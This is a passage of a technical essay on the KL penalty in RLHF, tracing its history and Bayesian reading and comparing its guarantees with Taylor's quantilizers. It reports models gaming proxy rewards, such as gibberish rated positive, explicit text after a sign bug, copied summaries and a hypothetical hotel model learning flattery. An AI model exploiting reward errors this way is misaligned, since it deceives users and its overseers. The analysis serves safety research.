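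R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / γ(y | x) )

The second term, averaged over the model's own outputs, equals β times the KL divergence, so the reward for each text can include the penalty directly.

Ziegler and colleagues gave the term three purposes:

- It acts as an entropy bonus, for the reason that the formula above makes visible.
- It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model had learned from comparisons of texts that GPT-2 wrote before tuning, so its scores for very different texts are extrapolations. As a further remedy, the team collected new comparisons during some of the training runs and refitted the reward model 19 times.
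- In the style tasks, it is part of the definition of the task. The instructions asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The second purpose is closest to Taylor's reasoning. Taylor assumed that the proxy is accurate on average over ordinary actions and unreliable elsewhere, and a reward model trained on samples from γ fits that description well. But Ziegler and colleagues wanted the model to stay close to natural language. They stated no limit on harm and didn't argue that GPT-2's ordinary output was safe.

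### What happened without the penalty

An appendix to the paper shows what a model wrote when the team trained it, without the penalty, to produce text that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. Whatever the prompt, the continuation began with an exclamation mark and the words "These These These sound flowed instantly", followed by "easily" several times. The classifier rated these continuations as 99.97% likely to be positive.

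In a further run, the team replaced the penalty with a plain entropy bonus. The text became slightly more varied but was still gibberish, and it scored just as well. An entropy bonus keeps the part of the penalty that rewards variety but drops the part that favours outputs likely under γ. In the example with a dull, a good and a garbled reply, entropy is highest when each reply has a probability of one third, so an entropy bonus alone would raise the garbled reply's probability from 4% towards 33%. The protection against gibberish must therefore come from the part that depends on γ.

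A bug showed that the KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest. That would normally have produced nonsense, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was that the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

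The summarisation models had a milder version of the problem. They learned to copy, and the model with the most human feedback copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The people giving feedback preferred these summaries to ones written by humans. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (19 September 2019), the team had asked them only to ensure accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of them were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. GPT-2 sometimes copied before tuning, so the penalty probably did little to discourage more copying.

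### Choosing the distance instead of the price

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences from γ, depending on the random numbers used to start them, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary. After each measurement, the program updated β as follows:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

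new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 nats and the model is at 14, the relative error is 0.4. The limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 9.5 nats the error is −0.05, and β falls by 0.5%. If the divergence stayed well above the target, β would grow about sevenfold over 100 updates.

The KL target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token. At that level, a typical token in the tuned model's writing was about 1.5 times as likely as before tuning, and a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as likely. A model can therefore stay recognisably close to ordinary text and still have very large probability ratios for whole outputs.

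Researchers then carried the penalty from one paper to the next. Six of the eight people who wrote the GPT-2 paper also worked on Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. That paper applied the method to summaries on a larger scale and kept a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Ouyang and Wu, who both worked on it, are the first two names on the InstructGPT paper.

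### Looking for quantilizers in the citations

Taylor posted the main proofs in September 2015, before the first version of *Sequence Tutor* appeared in November 2016, so Taylor's work could have influenced this history. But neither *Sequence Tutor* nor the paper by Ziegler and colleagues cites Taylor. The dialogue paper's account of related work traces the penalty to KL control and doesn't discuss quantilizers.

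Later writers give the same ancestry. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) cites three papers by Jaques and one by Kappen. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts the history with dialogue agents and describes KL control as a technique that soon became central to fine-tuning. (The accompanying lecture, RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, attaches the dialogue agents to Jaques's 2017 publication. That publication is *Sequence Tutor*, which is about melodies and molecules.)

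Researchers who did build on quantilizers cited them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a safety paper that analyses quantilizers, cites Taylor's workshop paper and thanks Taylor for comments. This makes it somewhat less likely that language researchers used the idea without citing it, but only somewhat, because safety theorists had more reason to mention it.

Despite the missing citation, there are signs that some people around OpenAI's project knew about quantilizers. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, proofread the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, and Ziegler and colleagues thank him for comments on the GPT-2 paper. The 2017 paper also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had written with others in 2016. Both also co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Christiano is its contact for correspondence. The two lines of work also shared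 readers through the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, which summarised Taylor's and Carey's work on quantilizers in one issue and the GPT-2 paper in another.

Christiano's account would be especially useful, but the paper contains no remark from him or anyone else on how the penalty relates to quantilizers. The positive evidence all points to KL control as the source. Ziegler and colleagues named the work they followed, and their formula is the one Jaques had used, in different notation. Even if someone on the team saw the resemblance to quantilizers, Jaques and colleagues had already supplied the method and tested it on language. Independent invention would not be surprising either, since Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at quantilization itself without Taylor's work.

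### When writers connected the two

Writers connected quantilizers with language models before they connected them with the KL penalty. In LessWrong's list of posts on quantilization, Jermyn's July 2022 post is the earliest whose title pairs quantilizers with generative models, and it discusses selecting among sampled answers. In a short comment on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, one writer treated GPT-3 itself as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. Because that probability is tiny, the writer concluded that any guarantee would be very weak.

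*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) came close to Taylor's reasoning. It recommends the KL penalty partly because of the Bayesian explanation by Korbak and colleagues, and partly because developers usually don't want a model to "unboundedly maximize the reward". A developer who asks for a text with more of some property seldom wants the text that has the most of it. This reasoning also supports quantilizing, though Taylor argued for it from unknown costs rather than from what a request means.

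Researchers had explicitly linked the KL penalty to quantilization by October 2024 at the latest. That month, Cohen and colleagues listed the papers by Jaques and Ziegler as examples of KL regularisation, and in the next sentence named quantilization as a closely related approach, citing Taylor, Carey and the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards. This was nine years after Taylor's proofs and five years after the GPT-2 paper, so the comparison is a later interpretation of a method already in wide use.

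### Quantilization by accident

One commenter on LessWrong has argued that the field adopted quantilization unintentionally. The commenter describes the KL penalty as a more mathematically elegant version of Taylor's idea, because developers take a distribution known to be reasonably safe and optimise within bounds around it. In the commenter's account, developers added the penalty mainly because outputs "turned to mush" without it, rather than out of concern about alignment. The commenter warns that developers who never wanted the safety properties have no reason to preserve them. They may drop the penalty or keep resetting the reference model to the latest version, which would let many small departures add up to a large one.

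The GPT-2 paper supports the part about mush, with its repeated "easily" and its reliance on the penalty for coherence. The rest is less well supported. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted to keep the policy where the reward model could be trusted, and Jaques had distrusted hand-made rewards from the beginning. Both groups were deliberately guarding against a faulty proxy, the problem Taylor set out to solve. Ziegler and colleagues even introduced their project as a step towards making reinforcement learning "practical and safe", though they based their safety argument on communication between people and AI systems and did not mention the penalty there. The likeness to Taylor's design does look accidental, as does any safety that comes from γ being harmless as well as fluent.

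Another commenter, replying to an introduction to quantilizers, thought that the likeness leaves out the important part of Taylor's work, the optimality theorem. In this commenter's view, keeping a policy near a safe one was never the important part, and modern RLHF does it anyway. The commenter wrote that designers who have a safe γ but know only that the hidden costs are never negative "might as well implement something like quantilization".

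The history of KL control favours this second reading. Researchers were already penalising departures from a prior policy in 2007, so the general idea wasn't Taylor's. Taylor added a reason for choosing a trusted prior, a proof of how much harm departing from it could cause, and a proof that no method does better under the same limit. Researchers brought the penalty to language models without any of these three additions, although Jaques and Ziegler chose sensible priors for their own reasons.

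The same commenter acknowledged that the penalty also has an optimality property, because perfect training would earn the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence. But the commenter said that in practice, common algorithms such as PPO, which Ziegler and colleagues used, seem to have difficulty reaching that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues had measured the shortfall in the sentiment task, where they knew the reward function exactly and could estimate the best possible policy by sampling many continuations from γ and reweighting them. A significant gap remained after two million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, but longer training largely closed it. At larger divergences, the estimate needed more samples than they could feasibly draw, so they couldn't tell how far their models were from the optimum.

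## The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible policy by reweighting samples from γ. That policy has an exact formula, and Korbak and colleagues based their explanation of the KL penalty on it. In their account, training with the penalty is a form of Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence. The mathematics belongs to an older framework called control as inference, from which KL control also follows.

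### Collapse onto the top-scoring text

Without a penalty, the training objective is the average reward of the model's texts. If one text has the highest reward, moving probability to it from any other text raises the average, so the best policy writes that text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, because a learner that had tried every possible text would still settle on the one with the highest reward. A perfect reward wouldn't prevent it either. The model would then write only the best text, but a language model is supposed to produce a variety of texts.

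Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution over outputs is useful even for translation or summarization, where someone might be content with the single best output. They say that a model with a full distribution can also show how uncertain it is, and that a language model's single most likely output is often poor.

They cite earlier research on translation, story writing, dialogue and code in which models lost fluency and variety. In one case, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Many different sentences would have earned the full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra, but the model ended up repeating "Paris" as often as it could.

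The argument about a single winner doesn't explain this result. When many texts tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them has the same average reward, so the objective doesn't favor a narrow mixture. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It proves that with a reward of 0 or 1, an ideal training step makes all successful texts more likely by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Real training steps rely on random samples, and in a simplified setting the sampling noise reduces variety over time even though its average effect on the model's parameters is zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the average-reward objective itself, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts collapse and needs careful tuning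 to prevent it.

### The best policy under the penalty

With the penalty, the objective for a policy π is

E_π[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ γ) = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · log( π(x) / γ(x) ) ]

Since r(x) equals β · log exp(r(x)/β), the two terms in the square brackets combine into one logarithm:

−β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / ( γ(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) )

The product γ(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, turns it into one:

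π*(x) = γ(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, and training on the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from π to π*. This is a different divergence from the one in the penalty, which measures how far π has moved from the reference model.

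Suppose a hotel's language model can answer a complaint in four ways. The reward model mistakenly gives its highest score to a reply that flatters the guest and ignores the complaint.

| Reply | Reward | γ | π* at β = 2 | π* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt apology | 0 | 0.50 | 0.315 | 0.012 |
| Polite apology | 1 | 0.30 | 0.312 | 0.052 |
| Apology with a refund | 2 | 0.19 | 0.326 | 0.242 |
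| Flattery | 4 | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.695 |

At β = 2, flattery has a weight of 0.01 · exp(4/2), or 0.074. The four weights add up to 1.585, so flattery's probability is 0.047. At β = 0.5, its weight is 0.01 · exp(4/0.5), or 29.8, out of a total of 42.9, so its probability is about 0.7. Every β points of additional reward multiply a text's weight by e, about 2.7. π* approaches γ as β grows, and concentrates on the reply with the highest reward as β shrinks towards zero.

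### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true. Dividing by the overall probability of the evidence gives the posterior. The formula for π* has the same form, with γ as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood and Z as the overall probability of the evidence.

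Korbak and colleagues model the evidence as a yes-or-no verdict on each text, with "yes" having probability exp(r(x)). A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or less. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing π*, because the weights and Z scale by the same factor. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, Z is the share of γ's output that is inoffensive, and π* at β = 1 is the distribution of γ's texts given that they are inoffensive.

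Other values of β change how much the evidence counts. At β = 0.5 the likelihood is squared, as if two independent judges had both said yes. A commenter on the Alignment Forum had the impression that developers use a much weaker penalty than the one that corresponds to a single update, which might be like counting every example 50 times.

Korbak and colleagues use this account to explain why the penalty preserves fluency and diversity. A text that is very unlikely under γ stays unlikely unless its reward is much higher than that of other texts, and texts with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities. Korbak and colleagues also regard the account as a justification from first principles, since the penalty follows from treating the language model as a distribution worth updating and is not just an ad hoc fix.

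How much diversity survives depends on β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states a formal result that the penalty prevents collapse, because π* gives a non-zero probability to every output that γ can produce. This is true but weak, because the probabilities can be tiny. At β = 0.1 in the hotel example, the three apologies together have a probability of about 4 in 100 million. In experiments on planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserved some of it but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

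### Choosing a target and approximating it

The Bayesian account separates the problem of choosing a target distribution from the problem of generating text from it. The target may not capture what people want, or the trained model may not match the target.

Designers can also define a target without exponentiating a reward. For example, if a chatbot must never curse but can otherwise talk normally, they can give every text with a curse a weight of 0 and every other text a weight of 1. The texts without curses then keep their relative probabilities under γ.

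There are also several ways to produce text from a given target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a case of variational inference, which searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior. Another is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. In the hotel example, a program could draw replies from γ and keep each with probability exp((r − 4)/β), where 4 is the highest reward. The replies the program keeps follow π* exactly. Each accepted reply takes about five draws at β = 2 and about seventy at β = 0.5.

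Korbak and colleagues also point to generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence with the target as the first argument and the model as the second. This is not reinforcement learning, but it gives comparable results. They credit the divergence with the success of both approaches, since reinforcement learning degenerates without it. The comparison covers only a few methods, so it supports their interpretation but does not prove it.

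The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters when the model can't match the target exactly. With the model first, as in RLHF, leaving out outputs the target often produces is penalized relatively lightly, so the model may cover only part of a varied target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses this to explain why reasoning models still lose variety under current training methods, including one that explicitly aims for a spread-out target. Putting the target first would encourage full coverage, but it requires samples from the target, which are hard to obtain.

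Buck and a commenter debated the same distinction in December 2022, under Buck's Alignment Forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. The commenter argued that human raters reward answers that merely sound well reasoned. In ordinary text, sounding well reasoned and being coherent tend to go together, and the commenter expected filtering to preserve that connection and reinforcement learning to break it. Buck replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces γ reweighted by the exponential of the reward, and that this doesn't generally seem worse in this respect than picking the best of several samples.

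Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, then built a small counterexample. An imaginary model mixes three components: one aims to be true and persuasive, one only true, and one only persuasive. Training can change the mixture but not the components. If the merely persuasive component is the most persuasive on average, rewarding persuasiveness gives it all the weight, and truthfulness is lost. Filtering the original model's output for persuasiveness would have raised truthfulness as well. At first Marks couldn't see how this fitted the formula for π*, since adding a small KL penalty would hardly change the result. The result differs from π* because no mixture of the three components can represent π*. Paul Christiano agreed that, with a KL penalty, only a limit on what the model can represent can cause such a mismatch. The example therefore shows that training can fail to reach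 π*, but it is little evidence of how often real language models fail this way.

Korbak (2024) adds a similar caveat in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*. RLHF conditions the model on human preferences "in the limit", when training reaches its optimum. Korbak leaves open the stronger hypothesis that models trained in practice behave like conditioned versions of γ.

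### A quantilizer as a Bayesian update

A quantilizer also performs a Bayesian update on γ. Its evidence is the event that a draw from γ lands in the top fraction q. The likelihood is 1 for an action above the cut-off and 0 for one below it, and the event has probability q. Bayes' rule gives

π(a) = γ(a) · 1 / q

for actions above the cut-off, which is Taylor's rule. An action at the cut-off can have a likelihood in between. Strategy D in the share-trading example had a prior of 0.15 and a likelihood of two thirds, which gives 0.15 · (2/3) / 0.2 = 0.50, as before.

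In the hotel example, the refund and the flattery together make up exactly the top 20% of γ. The next table compares the two methods' likelihoods, with the exponential weights scaled so that the highest is 1.

| Reply | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | KL penalty, β = 2 | KL penalty, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt apology | 0 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Polite apology | 0 | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
| Apology with a refund | 1 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
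| Flattery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Probability of the evidence* | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| *Posterior probability of flattery* | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.695 |

The quantilizer and the penalty at β = 2 give flattery almost the same probability here, but they respond differently to a larger mistake. If the reward model scored flattery at 10 instead of 4, the quantilizer would still produce it 5% of the time, because the ranking would be the same. Under the penalty, its probability would rise from about 5% to about 50%. The penalty's exponential weight depends on the sizes of the rewards, which helps if they are meaningful and does damage if they are badly wrong. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so it also discards sound information. It treats the refund and the flattery alike, and it never gives the polite apology.

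The quantilizer and π* both minimize KL divergence from γ, but under different constraints. The quantilizer requires every output to clear the cut-off, while π* only requires the average reward to reach a given level. Only the constraint on the average allows one output's extreme score to make up for low scores on other outputs.

In the December 2022 debate, Lawrence Chan gave the extreme example of a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 produces the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws. Chan thought it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to choose a KL penalty that improved the reward without producing that sentence repeatedly. The formula for π* supports his view. If all the sentences are equally likely under γ, keeping the adversarial sentence's probability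 below one half requires a β above roughly 7,200. At that strength, the best normal sentence is only about 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training barely improves the choice among normal sentences.

The difference disappears when the reward can only be 0 or 1. π* then multiplies the probability of every successful text by the same factor, and as β approaches 0, π* approaches γ conditioned on success. This limit is a quantilizer whose q equals γ's success rate. Huang and colleagues treat this conditional distribution as the implicit target of reinforcement learning with such rewards.

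### Prompts and labels as evidence

Jermyn's 2022 post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, had already described a quantilizer as a sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. The prompt and the selection by score each serve as evidence. The comment in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) that treated GPT-3 as a quantilizer also relies on conditioning, in this case on the prompt.

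A reader told Jermyn that selection would be unnecessary if the training data came with rewards. A model trained on recordings of people playing the video game Breakout, together with their scores, could generate play conditional on a score in the top 5%. The reader expected few datasets to contain rewards unless someone added them.

Korbak's thesis describes an experiment that did add them. In conditional training, each piece of training text carries a marker that shows whether it scored well, and the user later asks for text that follows the "good" marker. This method worked best overall of five ways to use feedback during pretraining. In a test for leaks of personal information, models pretrained with feedback withstood ten rounds of automated attack before they behaved as badly as a model given feedback only in fine-tuning behaved after one round. Korbak also tried fine-tuning with a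 KL penalty, but left it out of the comparison because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The models had only 124 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that conditional training would beat RLHF at a larger scale.

### When the evidence is wrong

Bayes' rule gives the right amount to revise a prior if the likelihoods are right. At β = 0.5, the hotel's model flatters guests 69.5% of the time. This is the correct posterior for the evidence it received, but that evidence came from a faulty reward, so the update carries the fault into the model's behavior.

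Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given. They acknowledge in their limitations section that it is "always a proxy for the underlying task preferences", and that a language model can learn to exploit its errors. They don't say how much harm such errors could do, so their account has nothing like Taylor's limit on hidden cost. They also note that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β and doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but nothing by Taylor.

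Taylor's agent stays near γ only because the proxy may be wrong, whereas Korbak and colleagues would keep the model near γ even with a perfect reward, to preserve variety. Their explanation could be right about fluency without giving any reason to expect safety.

The thesis is closer to Taylor's reasoning. Korbak argues that designers can never be certain they have the right reward function, and that internet text, despite its faults, contains a lot of information about what people want. Staying close to it could keep a system from acting "in ways that are unthinkable for humans". This is an argument for a trusted γ, though it again lacks a figure for how much protection the prior provides.

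### Principle or stopgap

When Korbak posted the argument on the Alignment Forum in 2022, readers disagreed about whether staying near the reference model is justified in principle. One commenter accepted the mathematics but thought that a model should often converge on the single answer that looks best given the available information. The commenter argued that a developer who wants ten different answers can reward variety directly, and that keeping the model close to web text is a strange way to get it. They considered the penalty "more of a hack", useful mainly for keeping the model exploring and for slowing its changes enough that the reward model can keep up.

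Another commenter replied that this assumes people will eventually be able to give good feedback even on a goal as complex as telling the truth. If they never can, closeness to existing data is an important protection against optimising bad feedback. Closeness is also desirable in a model meant to predict the world, because conditioning a predictor leaves it a predictor. A further reply argued that keeping the policy near web text makes the reward model's task easier, since it then has to be accurate only on such text.

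Other readers asked why collapse onto a truly optimal output would be bad, since someone who wants the shortest path through a maze doesn't need a range of slightly longer ones. A reply defending the Bayesian view attributed the disagreement to different ideas of what a language model is for. Closeness to γ may be only a means to an end if the model is meant to act in the world, but it may be valuable in itself if the model is meant to store human knowledge and common sense.

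The dispute over feedback is the one that bears on safety, and it depends on whether rewards will ever be good enough to make the KL penalty unnecessary. Those who called the penalty a stopgap expected that they would be, while its defenders doubted it. The Bayesian derivation can't settle this, because it holds whether the reward is good or bad.

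## What a KL limit guarantees and what a quantilizer guarantees

Taylor's guarantee holds even when the reward is bad, which is when a safety guarantee is needed most, but it requires a cap on every probability ratio. A KL limit caps only the average log ratio, which can stay low while a single ratio becomes very large. The two limits differ most for events that are very rare under γ, as disasters usually are.

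### The probability of a rare event

Suppose a bad event has probability p under γ and P under the new policy π. The event can be one output or a class of outputs, such as every reply that explains how to make a poison. A q-quantilizer multiplies each output's probability by at most 1/q, so P is at most p/q.

For a policy whose KL divergence from γ is at most K, the derivation has two steps. The first is to sort all outputs into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't, and to compare π with γ on the groups alone. Merging outputs in this way can't increase the divergence, since an observer who learns only which group an output belongs to gains no more evidence on average than one who reads the output. (*On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) uses the same step to compare measures of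 privacy.) Therefore

K ≥ P · log(P/p) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

The second step separates the terms that contain p from those that don't:

K ≥ P · log(1/p) + (1 − P) · log(1/(1 − p)) − H(P)

H(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. It is largest for a fair coin, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is

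P ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives this bound in almost the same form and credits the technique to Haroutunian.

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under γ, and the KL limit K is log 10, or 2.30 nats. This limit allows a fair comparison with a 0.1-quantilizer, whose KL divergence from γ is also log 10 because each of its outputs is 10 times as likely as under γ (leaving aside an action split by the cut-off). The quantilizer produces the event with a probability of at most one in 100,000. The KL limit allows a probability of up to 2.996/13.816, or 21.7%. Solving the first inequality without the simplifications gives 20.3%.

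A policy can reach that figure. It makes every output in the event about 203,000 times as likely as γ does and multiplies the probability of everything else by 0.797. Its log ratio is 12.2 for a fifth of its outputs and −0.23 for the rest, which averages to 2.30. The factor of 203,000 uses little of the limit because its logarithm is only 12.2.

| Probability under γ | Maximum for the 0.1-quantilizer | Maximum under a KL limit of log 10 |
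|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 9.5% |

Between the second row and the last, the event becomes a million times rarer under γ. The quantilizer's maximum falls by the same factor, while the KL limit's maximum only halves. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) makes the more general point that the KL penalty need not grow in proportion to a shift in rare, extreme outputs.

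Cohen and colleagues write that a KL penalty ensures that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy "remain very unlikely". With K at log 10, the limit guarantees that an event stays below 1% only if its probability under γ is about 1 in 10¹⁰² or less. A specific 200-token text can easily be that improbable, since an average token probability of 0.3 is enough. But a kind of harm usually covers a great many texts, and their probabilities add up. The claim is therefore safe for exact texts and for things γ never does, but too strong for most events a designer would want to rule out.

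### When the average behaves like the maximum

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compared the same two limits as ways to bound the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. In place of γ, it used a "safe" model trained without access to that work, which could produce a copy only by accident. If no single output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model, then no set of outputs is either. This includes the set of all copies of the work, so copying is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be by accident.

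For a KL limit they needed an extra assumption, that the log ratio is nearly the same for almost all of the new model's outputs. If it stays within a fraction ε of its average except with probability δ, then, in nats,

P ≤ exp((1 + ε) · K) · p + δ

In the one-in-a-million case above, the log ratio is far from constant. An ε of 1.1 is wide enough to include the value −0.23 but not 12.2, which occurs 20.3% of the time, so δ is 0.203 and accounts for nearly all of the bound. For a quantilizer without a split action, the log ratio is exactly constant, so ε and δ are both zero and the formula reduces to Taylor's p/q. To use a KL figure as a safety guarantee, a developer would therefore have to report the spread of the log ratios as well as their average. Even a large sample could miss the log ratios that matter if the policy rarely produces the dangerous outputs.

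### Best for a given ratio, best for a given average

A quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy reward possible for a given largest ratio. The exact optimum π* under a KL penalty achieves the highest possible for a given average log ratio, which β determines.

The hotel example, in which the reward model wrongly gives flattery the top score, shows how different the two optima are. The table compares the 0.2-quantilizer with two KL-penalised policies, one with the same divergence and one with the same largest ratio.

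| Policy | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence | Largest ratio | Probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model γ | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 2.10 | 1.61 | 5 | 5% |
| π* with the same KL (β = 0.667) | 2.59 | 1.61 | 42 | 42% |
| π* with the same largest ratio (β = 1.91) | 1.18 | 0.13 | 5 | 5% |

At equal divergence, the KL optimum has the higher proxy reward because it flatters guests eight times as often as the quantilizer. At an equal largest ratio, the quantilizer's gain in proxy reward over γ is about three times the KL optimum's. A designer who trusts the size of the scores will prefer the KL optimum. A designer worried about a hidden cost of unknown size should compare policies at equal largest ratios, where the quantilizer has the higher proxy reward by Taylor's theorem.

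Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for how much proxy reward the KL optimum gains over γ:

gain = β · [ KL(π* ‖ γ) + KL(γ ‖ π*) ]

In the third row this is 0.667 · (1.61 + 1.19) = 1.87, the difference between 2.59 and 0.72. They also rewrote the gain as a covariance under γ, so a developer can estimate the best achievable trade-off before any training by sampling from the reference model.

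### A cap on the ratio from bounded rewards

The KL optimum does have a cap on its probability ratios if the proxy reward has a limited range. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R. The ratio for an output x is

π*(x) / γ(x) = exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The numerator is at most exp(R/β). Z is the average of exp(r/β) under γ, and it is at least 1 because no reward is negative. Each ratio is therefore at most exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this cap is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

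By the argument Taylor used for quantilizers, the cap extends to hidden costs. The expected hidden cost of π* is at most 22,000 times that of γ, the same guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 would give. Only the proxy reward needs a limited range, and designers can arrange that by clipping the scores. The hidden costs can be of any size. (*Catastrophic Goodhart* likewise lists a bounded reward as one way to prevent the failures that extreme reward errors cause.)

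The cap rises steeply as β falls. With R = 1, it is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5, and matching a 0.1-quantilizer takes a β of about 0.43. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same exponential expression and contrasts it with a penalty on both the KL divergence and the average ratio. Under this combined penalty, the largest ratio is of the order of 1 + R/β. At β = 0.1, that is 11, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

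The largest ratio is often far below exp(R/β). It comes close to that cap only if the top-scoring outputs are extremely rare under γ and nearly all other outputs score close to zero. If 1% of γ's outputs earn the full reward, Z is at least 221 at β = 0.1, and no ratio can exceed 100. However small β is, the largest ratio never exceeds one divided by the share of γ's outputs that earn the top score. If the reward is pass-or-fail and the reference model passes 20% of the time, the ideal policy makes no output more than five times as likely as before.

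Reward models trained on human preferences don't produce scores in a fixed range. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference model's outputs. For summarization, they set β to 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. If the scores spanned only four standard deviations, the cap exp(R/β) would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ for news articles and 10⁵⁸ for Reddit posts, which is too large to exclude anything in practice.

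### Why the entropy term matters

The cap relies on the entropy part of the KL penalty. Without that part, the objective is the average of r(x) + β · log γ(x), and the best policy always produces the same output. Jaques and colleagues tried this simpler penalty on melodies. In the hotel example, the best policy at β = 2 offers a refund every time. At β = 0.5 it flatters every time, which is 100 times as often as γ does.

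The contrast is much greater with a million sentences that are equally likely under γ. Suppose one scores 0.01 more than the others and β is 0.1. The simpler penalty is the same for every sentence, so the policy always writes the highest-scoring one, whose ratio is then 1,000,000. Under the full KL penalty, its ratio is about 1.1. If that sentence had a hidden fault, the first policy would repeat the fault in every output, while the second would produce it hardly more often than γ does.

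The entropy term makes this difference by raising the price of an output as the policy uses it more. Under the simpler penalty, each additional unit of probability on x costs the same amount, −β · log γ(x), whether π(x) is one in a million or one half. Under the KL penalty the cost of an additional unit is

β · ( log( π(x)/γ(x) ) + 1 )

which increases with the ratio. The optimum moves probability towards a high-scoring output until the rising cost cancels its advantage in reward. At that point the log ratios of any two outputs differ by exactly the difference between their rewards divided by β. With rewards between 0 and R they can differ by at most R/β, however many outputs there are. The simpler penalty has no such limit, and the finer the division of γ into separate outputs, the larger the ratio for whichever one the policy settles on.

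### Models that miss the optimum

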